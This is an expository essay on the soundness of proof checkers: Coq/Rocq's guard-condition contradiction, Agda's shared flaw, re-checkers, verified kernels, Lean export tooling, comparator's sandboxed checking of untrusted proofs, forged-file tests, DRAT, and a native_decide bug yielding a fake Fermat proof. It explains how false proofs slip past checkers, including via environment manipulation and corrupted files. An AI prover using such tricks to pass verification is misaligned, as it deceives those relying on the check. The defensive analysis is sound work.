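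Rocq was called Coq until 2025. In December 2013, Coq users derived False from the system's ordinary rules and an axiom that most mathematicians would consider harmless. In *critical-bugs.md*, a public list of serious bugs in Coq, the developers credit Schepler, Dénès and Azevedo de Amorim with the discovery and describe the problem as "not a bug per se but an incompatibility discovered late". The kernel worked as intended, but one of its rules was too permissive.

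### The guard condition and propositional extensionality

Lean's kernel handles recursion through recursors. Rocq and Agda also let a function call itself directly, which is convenient but dangerous. For example, someone could define a function f from numbers to proofs of False by setting f(n) = f(n). The types match, and because the calls never end, nobody has to supply a proof. If a checker accepted this definition, f(0) would prove False.

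Coq's guard condition therefore requires every recursive call to use a structurally smaller argument, meaning a part of the original one. A function that computes its result for n + 1 from its result for n satisfies this condition, because the successor of n contains n. Calling the function again on the same argument violates it. Real definitions often transform the argument before the recursive call, so the kernel needs detailed rules about which operations produce a result that still counts as smaller than the original argument.

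Propositional extensionality is the axiom that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. It makes 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6 the same proposition, because both are true. This is natural if you think of a proposition as a truth value. The axiom is optional in Rocq, where users can import it from *PropExtensionality.v* in the standard library. In Lean, it is one of the three standard axioms.

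The contradiction needs a proposition, Box, whose proofs each contain a function from proofs of False to proofs of Box. Such a function is easy to supply because False has no proofs, so the function never has to return anything. Box is therefore true, and so is "False implies Box", so propositional extensionality makes the two propositions equal.

A recursive function can take a proof of Box, extract the function inside it and call itself on that function. The extracted function proves "False implies Box", which equals Box, so it can also serve as a proof of Box. The guard condition counts it as smaller because it came from inside the original argument. But once the equality has turned it into a proof of Box, it contains another function to extract, so the calls can go on forever. Because the recursive function never has to return anything, its declared result can be a proof of False.

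In the mailing-list thread *newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, Dénès (2014) traced the problem to how the guard checker defined a smaller part. The definition was wrong for case analyses in which the type of the result can vary, such as converting a value along an equality. He already had a patch, but found it harder to fix the rule without also rejecting legitimate functions. He and Bruno Barras restricted the guard condition in October 2014. According to Coq's list, a standard library for sets that used the axiom had been inconsistent since it first appeared, in version 6.1 in the 1990s.

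### The same contradiction in Agda

Agda has its own termination checker, written in Haskell rather than Coq's OCaml, and it uses a different method to decide whether a recursion ends. Thorsten Altenkirch, a type theorist who took part in the thread, described Agda's method as more flexible than Coq's but less principled. Cody Roux asked whether anyone had tried the bug in Agda, and within hours Dénès posted a version of the Box argument that Agda accepted.

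Dénès was cautious about the result, admitting that he did not know Agda well. He had directly assumed that Box was equal to the type of functions from the empty type to Box. If that assumption was contradictory by itself, the result did not show a flaw in Agda.

Two replies suggest that the assumption was consistent. Altenkirch pointed out that the two types are isomorphic, so they are equal under univalence, an axiom that identifies isomorphic types. Roux (2014), in the same thread, thought that a set-theoretic model could also make them equal, by interpreting each as the same one-element set. Neither reply contains a full proof, but the assumption looks consistent under both univalence and ordinary set theory, which are very different accounts of what a type is. Agda had therefore most likely accepted a function it should have rejected.

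Altenkirch blamed a different part of Agda. Dénès had used `rewrite`, a feature that converts a value along an equality. According to Altenkirch, if the user writes out the conversion instead, the function no longer counts as structurally recursive, so he concluded that `rewrite` was incompatible with univalence. The two diagnoses are still similar, because in both systems a value still counted as a smaller part after an equality had changed its type.

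Vladimir Voevodsky, who proposed univalence, took the strictest position. In the same thread, he wrote that he trusted only constructions that can be expressed with eliminators (another name for recursors) (Voevodsky, 2014). Lean's kernel has the same restriction and no guard condition. The recursor for Box supplies results for the proofs of Box that the inner function returns, but not for the inner function itself, so it cannot express the recursive call that caused the problem.

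A second contradiction followed in February 2014, this time using coinductive types, whose elements can be infinite, such as an endless stream of numbers. A recursive definition of such an element doesn't have to end, but it must produce some output before each recursive call. Dénès again found that an equality between propositions could defeat Coq's check for this, and at first he was unsure whether the implementation was to blame. Abel (2014), in *Propositional extensionality*, then reproduced the contradiction in Agda. Dénès took this as a sign that the problem was "more than just an implementation bug".

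The coinductive case is weaker evidence against Agda. Andreas Abel noted that the case concerned an old mechanism for infinite objects that had never been sound. He could not reproduce the problem with the newer mechanism, partly because `rewrite` did not yet work with it.

In the Box case, though, two systems with different code and different termination checkers failed because of the same idea. This is a common-mode failure in the written logic, and having separate authors doesn't prevent it when they both believe the idea.

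According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, Rocq's guard checker records which parts of an inductive type are recursive but does not recheck this record after transport along an equality changes it. The demonstration derives a contradiction using two axioms that follow from univalence. VulnCheck attributes the contradiction to the guard checker because the axioms are consistent with Rocq's logic. When the advisory appeared in 2026, Rocq's developers had a proposed fix but had not merged it.

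Another guard bug, described in VulnCheck's *guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint via unchecked cross calls*, required no axioms. It first appeared in Coq 8.20 and lasted until Rocq 9.2.0, in a year when a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq.

### How often Rocq's re-checker shares a bug

Rocq comes with a second checker, rocqchk (formerly coqchk), which reads the compiled files that the main program produces and rechecks them in a separate process. The developers' bug list has a field for the versions of rocqchk that each bug affected, so readers can count how many bugs affected both programs.

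The counts below come from the list shipped with Coq 8.20.0 in September 2024. They include each entry once, categorized by that field, and exclude the one bug that the developers consider probably not exploitable. An entry counts as unknown if its field gives only a change to a development version.

| Which program had the bug | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Both | 10 |
| The main program, and possibly the re-checker | 1 |
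| Only the re-checker | 1 |
| Only the main program | 27 |
| No clear information about the re-checker | 16 |
| Total | 55 |

Of the 37 bugs in the main program for which we know whether the re-checker was also affected, 27, or nearly three quarters, did not affect it. But 19 of those 27 involved the virtual machine or the native compiler, which speed up computation in the main program and which the re-checker doesn't have. Of the remaining 18 bugs, the re-checker shared 10.

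Much of the re-checker's record therefore comes from the features it leaves out. This supports Paulson's preference for small kernels, because omitted components can't introduce bugs. It is weaker evidence about what happens when both programs must implement the same feature. In a Rocq forum thread, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, the contributor silene warned that the kernel, coqchk and the part of Rocq that fills in missing details "share a lot of code".

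In 2006 Coq's developers added template polymorphism, which lets a type such as "list" adapt to the universe of its elements. The code failed to collect some of the constraints that keep universes apart, and Coq's checker, coqchk, shared the bug. The developers fixed it in 2019, after finding that both versions of coqchk they tested, 8.4 and 8.9, accepted an invalid proof that relied on it. They rated the risk of someone triggering the bug by chance as moderate.

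The field shows only that both programs were affected, and they may have made different mistakes. For example, from version 8.10, coqchk failed to check certain labels that record whether a value is proof-irrelevant. This did no harm until version 8.19, when a new bug made the main program produce wrong labels that coqchk could not catch.

The re-checker has also had successes. Enrico Tassi found one soundness bug by running coqchk on the Mathematical Components library, a large collection of ordinary mathematics. The main program had failed to save some universe constraints in its compiled files, and the developers thought a user could have exploited the bug by mistake. The second checker revealed this unknown bug during normal use, which did not happen with the Lean bugs of summer 2026.

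Rocq's re-checker, coqchk, can also catch problems missed by the command that lists a theorem's assumptions. According to VulnCheck's *print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking inlined through parameter inline*, a module can prove False with universe checking switched off, and the command then reports no assumptions. coqchk rejects the compiled file. A participant in the forum thread recommends it as the safer choice for such cases.

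The list is least informative about the guard condition. Five of its entries, including the one on the conflict with propositional extensionality, concern guard checks, and all five have a question mark in the field for the re-checker, coqchk. If coqchk applied the guard condition as it was then understood, it would have accepted the contradiction too.

### What verifying a checker proves

Some researchers try to remove coding mistakes by proving a checker correct. They write the rules of the logic as a mathematical specification, write the checker in a language that allows proofs about programs, and prove that the specification allows every proof the checker accepts. An overflowing counter or a forgotten comparison would normally make the correctness proof fail until somebody fixed the program.

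Carneiro's lean4lean is such a project for Lean. He kept the specification simpler than the data structures inside the checker to make it easier to reason about. By the end of 2024 he had proved several basic properties of the rules, including that a valid derivation stays valid when you replace a variable with any expression of the same type.

Other properties were still conjectures. The most important is unique typing, which means that any two types of the same expression are definitionally equal. Carneiro needs it in some form to prove the checker correct. His 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, included a proof, but he has since found an error in it. The proof sorted derivations into numbered layers. When an expression from layer j replaced a variable in an expression from layer i, the proof required the result to stay within the larger of i and j, but only the weaker limit i + j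 holds.

In the version published in 2026, Carneiro reports proving parts of the kernel correct, and finding and fixing one soundness bug in the process. The bug appears to be the overflow in Lean's expression data. Finding it was a useful result for an unfinished project, although the work had not covered nested inductive types in time to expose the July bug.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is the corresponding project for Rocq. Its developers have verified a checker for a large core of Rocq's logic, but their proof depends on two substantial assumptions. The first is normalization, roughly the claim that no well-typed computation runs forever. Normalization implies that the logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The developers therefore have to assume normalization or something similar.

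The second assumption is that the checker for the guard condition, which the proof treats as a black box, has certain good properties. In 2025 researchers had a complete copy of this guard checker in Rocq itself but had not yet verified it. To verify it, they would first have to work out a specification from the existing OCaml code, since the guard checker had grown through contributions from many people. If they copied the rule as it stood, they would also copy any mistake in it.

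Suppose that in 2012 ten teams had each verified a Coq checker against the guard condition of the time. Even if all ten correctness proofs had been flawless, every checker would have accepted the contradiction with propositional extensionality. Verification would have made each program follow the specification exactly, removing the differences between them. That is good when the specification is right, but it also means that every checker shares any error in the specification.

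Writing the rules down precisely makes errors in them easier to find, as Carneiro's discovery about his own thesis shows. But a proof that a program follows its specification doesn't show that the specification is consistent.

### What the consistency proof for Lean covers

Researchers can also study the specification itself. Carneiro proved in his thesis that Lean's logic, with its three standard axioms, is consistent if set theory is. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) reproduces the exact assumptions, which are ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory) and the existence, for every natural number n, of n inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

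The proof of Lean's consistency interprets each type as a set and each element as a member of that set. A proposition becomes either the empty set or a set with one member. Two true propositions have the same set, which makes propositional extensionality true, and a set with one member cannot contain two different proofs, which gives proof irrelevance. Inaccessible cardinals provide sets big enough for Lean's universes. A proof of False would have to be a member of the empty set, so if Lean could prove False, the set theory used in the proof would also be contradictory.

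This is a strong reply to the worry about shared rules. In 2014, Roux felt the lack of a set-theoretic model of this kind for Coq, and found it "very disturbing" not to be able to interpret propositions as truth values. If somebody had tried to build a complete model for Coq with its guard condition, the Box function should have caused trouble, because no set-theoretic function could represent it.

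The error that Carneiro found in his thesis does not undermine the consistency result, because he can build the model without unique typing. He also showed that no weaker large-cardinal assumption would suffice, since Lean can construct models of ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals.

Set theory is a better foundation for this purpose than normalization. According to Broekhoff, normalization fails for Lean because Lean's rules about propositions allow computations that never end. MetaRocq's first assumption would therefore be false for Lean, although Lean may still be consistent.

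The consistency proof concerns the logic as it stood in 2019, before Lean 4. Carneiro says that most of the kernel's newer features are mere abbreviations that don't change which theorems the logic can prove. But two additions change the theory significantly, and the proof doesn't cover them:

- Nested inductive types, the feature behind the July bug.
- Eta for structures, a rule that makes a structure definitionally equal to a copy rebuilt from its own fields.

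Broekhoff gives an example that fits the second addition. In today's Lean, any two elements of a type with a single element are definitionally equal, even if both are variables. The comparison procedure in the thesis has no such rule. The difference matters because the consistency proof can still apply if the kernel recognizes fewer equalities than the written rules allow, but not if it recognizes more.

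Neither addition is known to cause a contradiction, and there is little reason to expect a rule as natural as eta to cause one. Carneiro cites other work that covers some of the changes, but the 2019 theorem does not prove that the logic of Lean 4 is consistent.

The theorem also doesn't cover any particular program. If the comparison code has a bug, the kernel may accept an equality that the rules forbid, even if the rules are consistent. The full argument needs a consistent specification and a checker that provably follows it. Broekhoff's slides list eight stages toward this goal, and in January 2025 he placed Lean at the fifth, with a kernel written in Lean. The remaining stages were a formal version of the theory, a soundness proof for the kernel, and a machine-checked consistency proof.

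### Translating a proof into another logic

A user who doesn't want to rely on one specification can translate the proof into a different logic and check it there. Checking a proof in a different logic is closer to what Littlewood and Miller meant by a different method than rewriting the same kernel in another language is. Ecosyste.ms' *coq/coq issues and pull requests* shows that Rocq's developers keep one such translator, a Lean importer, in their automatic tests.

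The Box contradiction is a simple test of how much protection comes from translating a proof into another logic. Dénès translated the contradiction by hand for Agda, which also accepted it. Agda was different enough to need a new program and a new termination checker, but it shared the same wrong idea.

Lean would have been a better choice. Translating the function into Lean would have required expressing it with a recursor, and no recursor could supply the recursive call. The translation would have failed, and someone investigating the failure might have found the flaw in Coq. So the target logic should handle the doubtful feature differently. This is hard to arrange in advance, because before December 2013 few people had reason to doubt this part of the guard condition.

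A translation from Lean to Rocq should be good at catching coding faults in Lean's kernel, since Rocq's developers wrote their kernel separately. It is a less convincing check on the logic, because both systems use a version of the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, with universes, inductive types and a special universe for propositions. The translation must also make Rocq behave more like Lean by assuming propositional extensionality, the axiom that contradicted the guard condition in 2013, for any theorem that uses it.

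Proof irrelevance causes a similar problem. Rocq has an optional proof-irrelevant universe, SProp, and a further option brings its treatment of equality closer to Lean's. Broekhoff notes that normalization fails in Rocq too when this option is on. A user who chose Rocq for its different foundations would then be checking Lean proofs in a configuration without normalization, which MetaRocq's correctness proof assumes.

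The translator also becomes a partly trusted component. If it mistranslates a proof step, the second checker will normally reject the result, which wastes time but doesn't establish anything false. Errors in translating the theorem's statement or the definitions it relies on are more dangerous, because the checker may accept a proof of a different theorem. For example, a translator that turned every proposition into True would produce proofs that any checker accepts.

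A smaller, more realistic mistake could come from translating subtraction. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0. If a translator copies Lean's definition, the meaning stays the same. But the copy may be slow, so the translator's author may prefer the arithmetic built into the target system. Somebody must then show that the two subtractions agree in every case, including when the second number is larger. Otherwise the second checker may correctly verify a different theorem.

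A logic from another tradition, such as the higher-order logic of HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, would share fewer ideas with Lean, since it has no built-in rules for inductive types. But higher-order logic is much weaker than Lean. It cannot prove some of Lean's theorems about large universes, so a translator that covered all of Lean would have to add strong axioms. Most theorems in number theory or combinatorics should not need this extra strength, but their Lean proofs often use lemmas that Mathlib states for every universe. The translator would first have to find versions of those lemmas that higher-order logic can prove.

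## One exported proof file for every checker

Checking a Lean proof outside Lean, in the same logic or another, requires exporting it first. The usual tool is lean4export, a program from Lean's developers that writes finished proofs as text. nanoda reads this format, as does every entry in the Lean Kernel Arena. If lean4export dropped or changed something, all these checkers would receive the same wrong input, however independent their code.

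### From compiled file to text

After processing a source file, Lean saves the resulting definitions, theorems and axioms in a compiled `.olean` file. Lean can load this file straight into memory, and does not recheck its contents. The program lean4export loads compiled files and writes their declarations as text. According to WuProver's *lean4export*, the documentation for one copy of the program, the export includes everything the chosen files depend on, so the export of a short theorem may contain a large part of a library.

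The current format has one record per line in JSON, a common data format. An older format is easier to follow by eye. Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4* gives this example, which takes the second number out of a pair:

```
1 #NS 0 Prod
0 #EV 0
1 #EJ 1 1 0
```

The first line gives the number 1 to the name `Prod`, Lean's type of pairs. The second gives the number 0 to an expression made up of a single variable. The third defines expression 1 as a projection, and its last three numbers stand for the structure (name 1, `Prod`), the field (1, which is the second because counting starts at zero) and the value (expression 0). Larger expressions also refer to their parts by number, so the file needs to describe a repeated part only once. In July, the older nanoda failed to compare the structure's name, here `Prod`, with the value's type.

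The commands for names go back at least to Lean 2. Its documentation, *export format* (2016), describes a file with "only fully elaborated terms", so the file contains no tactics, notation or comments. By default, lean4export also omits annotations on expressions, which should not affect type checking. It also omits by default declarations marked `unsafe`, which programmers use for code outside the logic. If a theorem depended on an unsafe declaration, the file would refer to a declaration it did not contain, and a correct checker would reject the file.

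*Export format*, a chapter of the guide for people who write checkers, states that "the exporter itself is not a trusted component". This is reasonable for proofs, because a checker will normally reject a garbled one. For example, an early version of lean4export used the old text format, which could not handle spaces in names. When Mathlib gained declarations with such names, the exporter wrote them incorrectly. Two of the names differed only in their spacing, and the external checker stopped at a test that guards against confusing them. The JSON format encodes names safely.

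For theorem statements, the claim holds only if somebody reads the statements in the exported file. If an exporter altered a statement and its proof consistently, every checker would correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The chapter's remedy is a pretty printer, a part of the external checker that displays the file's declarations in readable notation so that a person can check them.

### Declarations that the kernel never checked

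While Lean runs, it keeps all known declarations in a table called the environment. A declaration normally enters the table after the kernel has accepted it, and Lean doesn't check it again. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, September 2023) warned Lean users that a metaprogram can write into the table directly. Lean then treats the new entry as a proved theorem, even if it is a bogus proof of False. Lean users call this environment manipulation. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran the command that lists a theorem's axioms, using Limperg's example, it reported none.

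Lean 3 did not have this weakness, because its environment was a C++ object that users could change only through a fixed set of functions. In Lean 4 the environment is ordinary Lean data. Mario Carneiro, who had known about the trick for some time, wrote in the same thread that he did not consider it a soundness bug, because the false theorem skips checking. Eric Wieser pointed out that users could cause the same problem by accident, for instance with a metaprogram that generates routine lemmas without sending them to the kernel.

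The remedy is to replay the declarations by starting a fresh process and sending every declaration to the kernel again, without running any of the metaprograms. Less than a day after Limperg's post, a Lean developer named Morrison had a prototype that caught both false theorems posted in the thread. The kernel rejected one because its proof did not match its statement. The other proof referred to the theorem it claimed to prove, which did not yet exist in the fresh environment.

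A second kernel adds no protection against this trick, because the official kernel would have rejected both theorems if it had received them.

lean4checker, a replay tool from Lean's developers, works on compiled files in this way. But it can only replay what is there. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, described a bug that came to light through a model from the AI company DeepSeek, in which an ordinary tactic caused Lean to leave a theorem out of the environment. Many people suggested lean4checker as the answer. Rute replied that it would not have been enough, because it does not check that the expected theorem exists. He asked for an official tool that would compare a submission with a reference statement and check its axioms as well. Volunteers had already built such tools, including one called SafeVerify.

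The tools also differ in what they still take from the process that ran the untrusted code:

| Tool | What it checks | What it still takes from the untrusted run |
|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | Every declaration that it finds | The compiled files, and which theorems are in them |
| SafeVerify | Declarations, expected statements and axioms | The compiled files |
| lean4export with an external checker | Every declaration in the export, with a different kernel | The exported text, including the theorem's statement |
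| comparator | Declarations, expected statements and axioms | Exported text, which it compares with a trusted export |

According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, Lean maps a compiled file into memory and follows the addresses inside it, so a carefully corrupted file might take over the program that loads it. lean4checker and SafeVerify both load these files. Untrusted code can also change other files on the computer while Lean is compiling it. SafeVerify's documentation on Reservoir warns of this and suggests compiling the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do.

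### How comparator works

Comparator combines the sandbox, the export, the comparison and the replay. Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO developed it with the organizers of AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. In December 2025, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025) still described it as a beta version at best. By July 2026, the Lean FRO's release notes called it the recommended way to check possibly dishonest proofs.

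The user writes a trusted file, `Challenge.lean`, that states the theorem and leaves the proof open. The other party supplies `Solution.lean`, which repeats the statement and proves it. Comparator then takes six steps:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox called landrun. Code in the sandbox can read the whole disk but can write almost nowhere except the project's build directory.
2. It runs lean4export on the compiled challenge, in a sandbox that cannot write to the build directory either.
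3. It compiles and exports the solution under the same restrictions.
4. It compares the two exports. Every declaration that the theorem's statement uses must be the same in both, and so must the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms on the permitted list.
6. It sends the declarations from the solution's export to the official kernel and, if the user has asked for it, has nanoda check them too.

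The official kernel uses fast arithmetic without first checking how a file defines addition. The comparison makes up for this too, because a solution that redefined addition would fail at the fourth step.

Comparator runs the final replay in its own process. This doesn't bring back the danger of sharing a process, which was the reason for replaying, because comparator has loaded only text and none of the submission's code has run there. The worst remaining outcome is that the kernel accepts something it should reject, and it would do the same in any other process.

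lean4export, however, does load the compiled solution, so a malicious submission might take control of it inside the sandbox. The attacker could then make it write any text at all, but that text would still have to pass the last three steps. For the solution, then, comparator does not need to trust the exporter. It does need the exporter to handle the challenge correctly. If a fault changed the statement in the same way in both exports, comparing them would reveal nothing.

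The guarantee on Reservoir has several other conditions. The challenge's imports must be trustworthy. The user must not have compiled the solution earlier, because the solution could have rewritten the challenge. The sandbox must work, and the recommended command includes a workaround for a known weakness in landrun. A user who doubts the sandbox can have the solution compiled on another machine and copy over the results.

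The last important condition is that the official kernel is correct. With nanoda switched on, at least one of the two kernels must be correct. Even two faulty kernels are safe together as long as they never accept the same invalid proof. In July, however, the false Collatz disproof passed both kernels for anyone who still had the older nanoda. In August, the proof that exploited the faulty test for propositions also passed both.

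One benchmark on Reservoir pins landrun, lean4export and comparator to exact versions so that everyone who runs it uses the same tools. Everyone also gets the same bugs in those tools until somebody updates the pinned versions.

### Bugs that survive the export

The Lean 4.33.0 release notes from the Lean FRO make it possible to see which soundness bugs a clean process stops and which it doesn't. The notes list twelve changes to the kernel and related code and describe five of them as fixes for soundness problems:

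| Fix | What had gone wrong | Did it affect comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| #14498 | The kernel accepted temporary variables in a finished declaration | No |
| #14609 | A fault in Lean's module system | No |
| #14616 | User names could clash with the kernel's names for nested types | No |
| #14577 | The kernel did not check an unused argument in a nested type | Yes |
| #14613 | The kernel did not recognize some universe levels as `Prop` | Yes |

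A sixth change, #14607, adds further checks for temporary variables. It closes a gap that the developers describe as a possible soundness issue that did not affect comparator. The other six changes are mostly precautions.

The first bug in the table is the one Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a kernel checks the body of a function, it replaces the function's argument with a temporary variable, which should be gone when the check ends. A metaprogram could give the kernel a declaration that still contained such a variable, but only by running in the kernel's own process, where, as the Lean FRO observes, it already had "other, blunter, ways" to cheat. The export format has no notation for temporary variables, which is probably why the bug could not reach comparator.

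The two bugs that did reach it needed no such unusual objects. The July proof, for example, relied on a badly typed expression, which is easy to write down, and lean4export correctly copied it. Exporting a proof removes anything the text cannot express, but it passes mathematical errors to every checker unchanged. A clean process is therefore enough to stop the first three bugs, but stopping the other two requires a kernel without the same gap.

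### Fields that a checker can trust or recompute

Besides what the user wrote, the export contains the recursor that the official kernel generated for each inductive type, including its computation rules. An external checker can install this recursor as it stands or generate its own from the type's constructors. If it installs the exported one, any error the official kernel made in generating it affects both checkers.

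The Lean Kernel Arena has tests with deliberately false entries of this kind. In its *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, the rule that should compute a result for n + 1 ignores n and returns the result for zero. A checker that adopts the rule gets one answer from the recursor and another from its fast arithmetic, and the disagreement leads to a proof of False. An earlier version of nanoda accepted this file. The Arena warns that a checker meant to verify the imported rules can easily compare them with themselves by mistake, so that they always match.

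Another field is a yes-or-no flag that marks a recursor as what Lean calls K-like. Equality, the standard example, is a proposition whose only constructor holds no data, so by proof irrelevance every proof of an equality is definitionally equal to that constructor. The kernel may therefore apply the recursor's rule to any such proof without first reducing it to the constructor. If the kernel did this for natural numbers, it would treat every number as zero. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-k-lie"* sets the flag for natural numbers anyway. In the published results, eighteen entries reject the file, and only a control program that reads files without checking them accepts it.

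Kiota, a checker written in Rust, does this as a policy. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, it derives both the flag and the computation rules itself "instead of trusting those export fields", which removes an input it would otherwise share with the official kernel. But the policy has to cover every kind of entry in the file, and it is easy to overlook one.

The file in the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "extra-rec"* contains `False`, its correct recursor, and a second, invented recursor declared as a proof of `False`. A checker that verifies only the expected recursors never examines the extra one. An obvious fix is to collect all the recursors declared as belonging to a type and compare the whole set with the correct one. This fix fails on *Test "orphan-rec"*, where the invented recursor is declared as belonging to no type. An earlier version of nanoda accepted that file too.

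In the late August results, nanoclo, nyaya, zignodamus, sokonanoda and still-nanoda accepted both files, while kiota and vow-lean-kernel rejected both. But kiota and vow-lean-kernel were the only checkers to accept the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "orphan-ctor"*, where the invented entry is a constructor instead of a recursor. Of the other five, four rejected it and nyaya crashed. By November, kiota also rejected it.

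A user who ran kiota and nanoclo in August would have caught all three forgeries, while a user who ran nanoclo and zignodamus would have missed two. Neither user could have predicted this from the programs' languages or authors. Checkers can handle all three files with one general rule, which is to add only the recursors and constructors they have derived from a type's declaration.

lean4export would not write such a file unless somebody had tampered with it or with its input. The forgeries therefore matter most to someone who receives an exported file from a stranger and runs only an external checker on it. Under comparator the official kernel also examines the file, and it rejected all of these tests.

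Recomputing a field can also miss an error if the code that does it is faulty. When the order-dependent cache in the official kernel produced a faulty recursor, lean4export wrote that recursor to the file. The affected versions of the kernel then checked the file by regenerating the recursor, but according to the Lean Kernel Arena, they made the same mistake and found nothing wrong. Any careful checker can detect a forged field by recomputing it, but detecting an error in the official kernel's own output takes a separate implementation, such as nanoda's, which caught this one.

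Some authors make the opposite mistake and require too much of a file. Two of the Lean Kernel Arena's tests are valid exports with gaps in the numbering of names or universe levels out of order. According to the Arena, evmlean, the checker that runs on a blockchain, handles both correctly and rejects the ten invalid files in the same group.

### DRAT checkers that followed a program instead of the definition

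Checkers that share a format can also make the same mistake if they all interpret it the same way but not as it is defined. This happened with DRAT, a format for proofs from SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several statements to hold, such as "x is true or y is false", and looks for values that satisfy every clause. Anyone can check the values it finds, and if it reports that none exist, it can write a DRAT proof to support the claim.

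A DRAT proof is a series of clauses to add to or delete from an original list. The checker confirms that each added clause cannot turn a solvable list into an unsolvable one. If the proof adds a clause that nothing can satisfy, the original list had no solution. Deletions speed up checking by keeping the list short.

DRAT-trim, the most popular checker, ignored deletions of clauses that forced the value of a single variable, such as "x is true". To carry out such a deletion, a checker has to undo everything it has inferred from that value, which is slow and complicated. Other checkers adopted the same behaviour. In *Two Flavors of DRAT* (2018), Adrián Rebola-Pardo and Armin Biere traced this behaviour to design decisions in early checkers and gave a separate, precise definition of the rules that the programs actually followed.

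Each set of rules accepts some proofs that the other rejects. Suppose a solver deletes the clause "x is true" but goes on using the fact. Under the original definition the later steps may fail, but a checker that ignores the deletion accepts them. Now suppose no other clause contains x, and the solver deletes "x is true" and adds "x is false". The original definition allows this because no remaining clause depends on x, but a checker that kept the deleted clause finds a contradiction and rejects the step.

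This shared departure cannot make the checkers accept a false conclusion. If a checker ignores a deletion and accepts the proof, the same proof without that deletion is valid under the original definition. The list of clauses therefore has no solution, even if the proof as written is invalid.

This damaged the standard because many solvers deleted clauses they were still using, and their developers had little reason to notice while the usual checkers accepted the results. In 2020 Johannes Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo presented a checker that carried out every deletion and was still competitive in speed. Many current solvers turned out to produce proofs that were incorrect under the original definition, and the two researchers published corrections for several of those solvers. Until solvers changed, a new checker written from the definition would have rejected proofs that every established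 checker accepted, and users would probably have blamed the new checker.

Lean checker developers face similar pressure to copy the official kernel, because its behaviour is often used in place of a written specification. Keeping a clause that a DRAT proof deletes is always safe, but copying an oddity of Lean's kernel may not be, as lean4lean's copy of the July bug showed.

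## Axioms, sorry and compiled evaluation that every checker accepts

Every checker can accept a worthless proof if the proof depends on a false axiom that the user has configured them to allow. This can happen even when the exported file reaches every checker undamaged and every checker applies the rules of the logic correctly.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, gives an example in which Lean 4.33.1 accepts a proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It is true, but Andrew Wiles needed years to prove it, and the formal proof that Anthropic announced has 13 million lines of Lean. The short proof derives a contradiction from a bug in how Lean handles text, which has nothing to do with numbers.

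### How a slice of text became a contradiction

Many Lean functions have two versions. The kernel uses the logical definition, while a running program uses compiled code, which for common operations is often a faster, handwritten replacement. According to The Lean Language Reference, a string is logically an array of bytes, but the compiled version also stores the string's length and uses optimized routines. The two versions should give the same result, but the kernel does not check that they do.

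Trail of Bits found that the logical definition of a low-level string-slicing function disagreed with its compiled version. If a program asks for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string because there is nothing there, but the compiled version returned the entire original string.

A bug like this normally only makes a program misbehave. This one led to a contradiction because the tactic `native_decide` accepts the result of compiled code as proved. To prove that a number is prime, for example, a user could call the ordinary tactic `decide`, and the kernel would work through the test by its own rules, which is safe but slow. With `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the test and runs it as a normal program. Lean developer Henrik Böving said this can be several orders of magnitude faster, in the discussion *Automated verification of native_decide*,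 started by GasStationManager (2025).

The fake proof evaluated the same slice in both ways. Ordinary evaluation proved that the slice was empty, and native evaluation proved that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

Trail of Bits found the bug while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. It affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The same function had a memory error, which Lean's developers fixed about three hours after the report. A contributor removed the disagreement five days after the report. Both fixes are in Lean 4.34.0, and Lean FRO's release notes list them as robustness fixes, separately from that version's kernel soundness fixes.

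Disagreements between compiled code and the logic are not unusual. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) reports that compiled code returned 1 for a calculation whose logical value was the largest 64-bit number, about 18 quintillion. Irving used the mismatch to derive False, and Böving posted a fix less than five hours later.

### Why the kernel was right to accept the proof

Since version 4.29, `native_decide` has declared each answer it gets as a new axiom. In the fake proof, the kernel received an axiom about the contents of the slice and a correct proof that the slice was empty, but not the compiled computation. The kernel correctly accepted the contradiction because it follows from those two statements by valid steps.

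Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, counts a proof of False as a soundness bug if the kernel accepts it without any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used a fourth axiom, which Lean had named `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, whereas the contradiction inside the Collatz disproof used no axioms. Carneiro called inconsistencies that involve compiled code "considerably more frequent than actual soundness bugs", which is to be expected because the compiler and its hand-written replacements are much larger than the kernel.

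Before Lean 4.29, the proof term contained a call to compiled code, which the official kernel ran while checking the proof. External checkers do not have Lean's compiler, so they could not check such proofs. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced the change to one axiom per computation. The new proofs are easier to inspect because each axiom states exactly what the compiled code is supposed to have shown.

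The change also removed an accidental protection. An external checker used to fail on any native computation, including a wrong one. Now it can process a proof that uses one like any other proof, and its verdict depends on whether the user permits the axiom.

### Correct checkers agree about a false axiom

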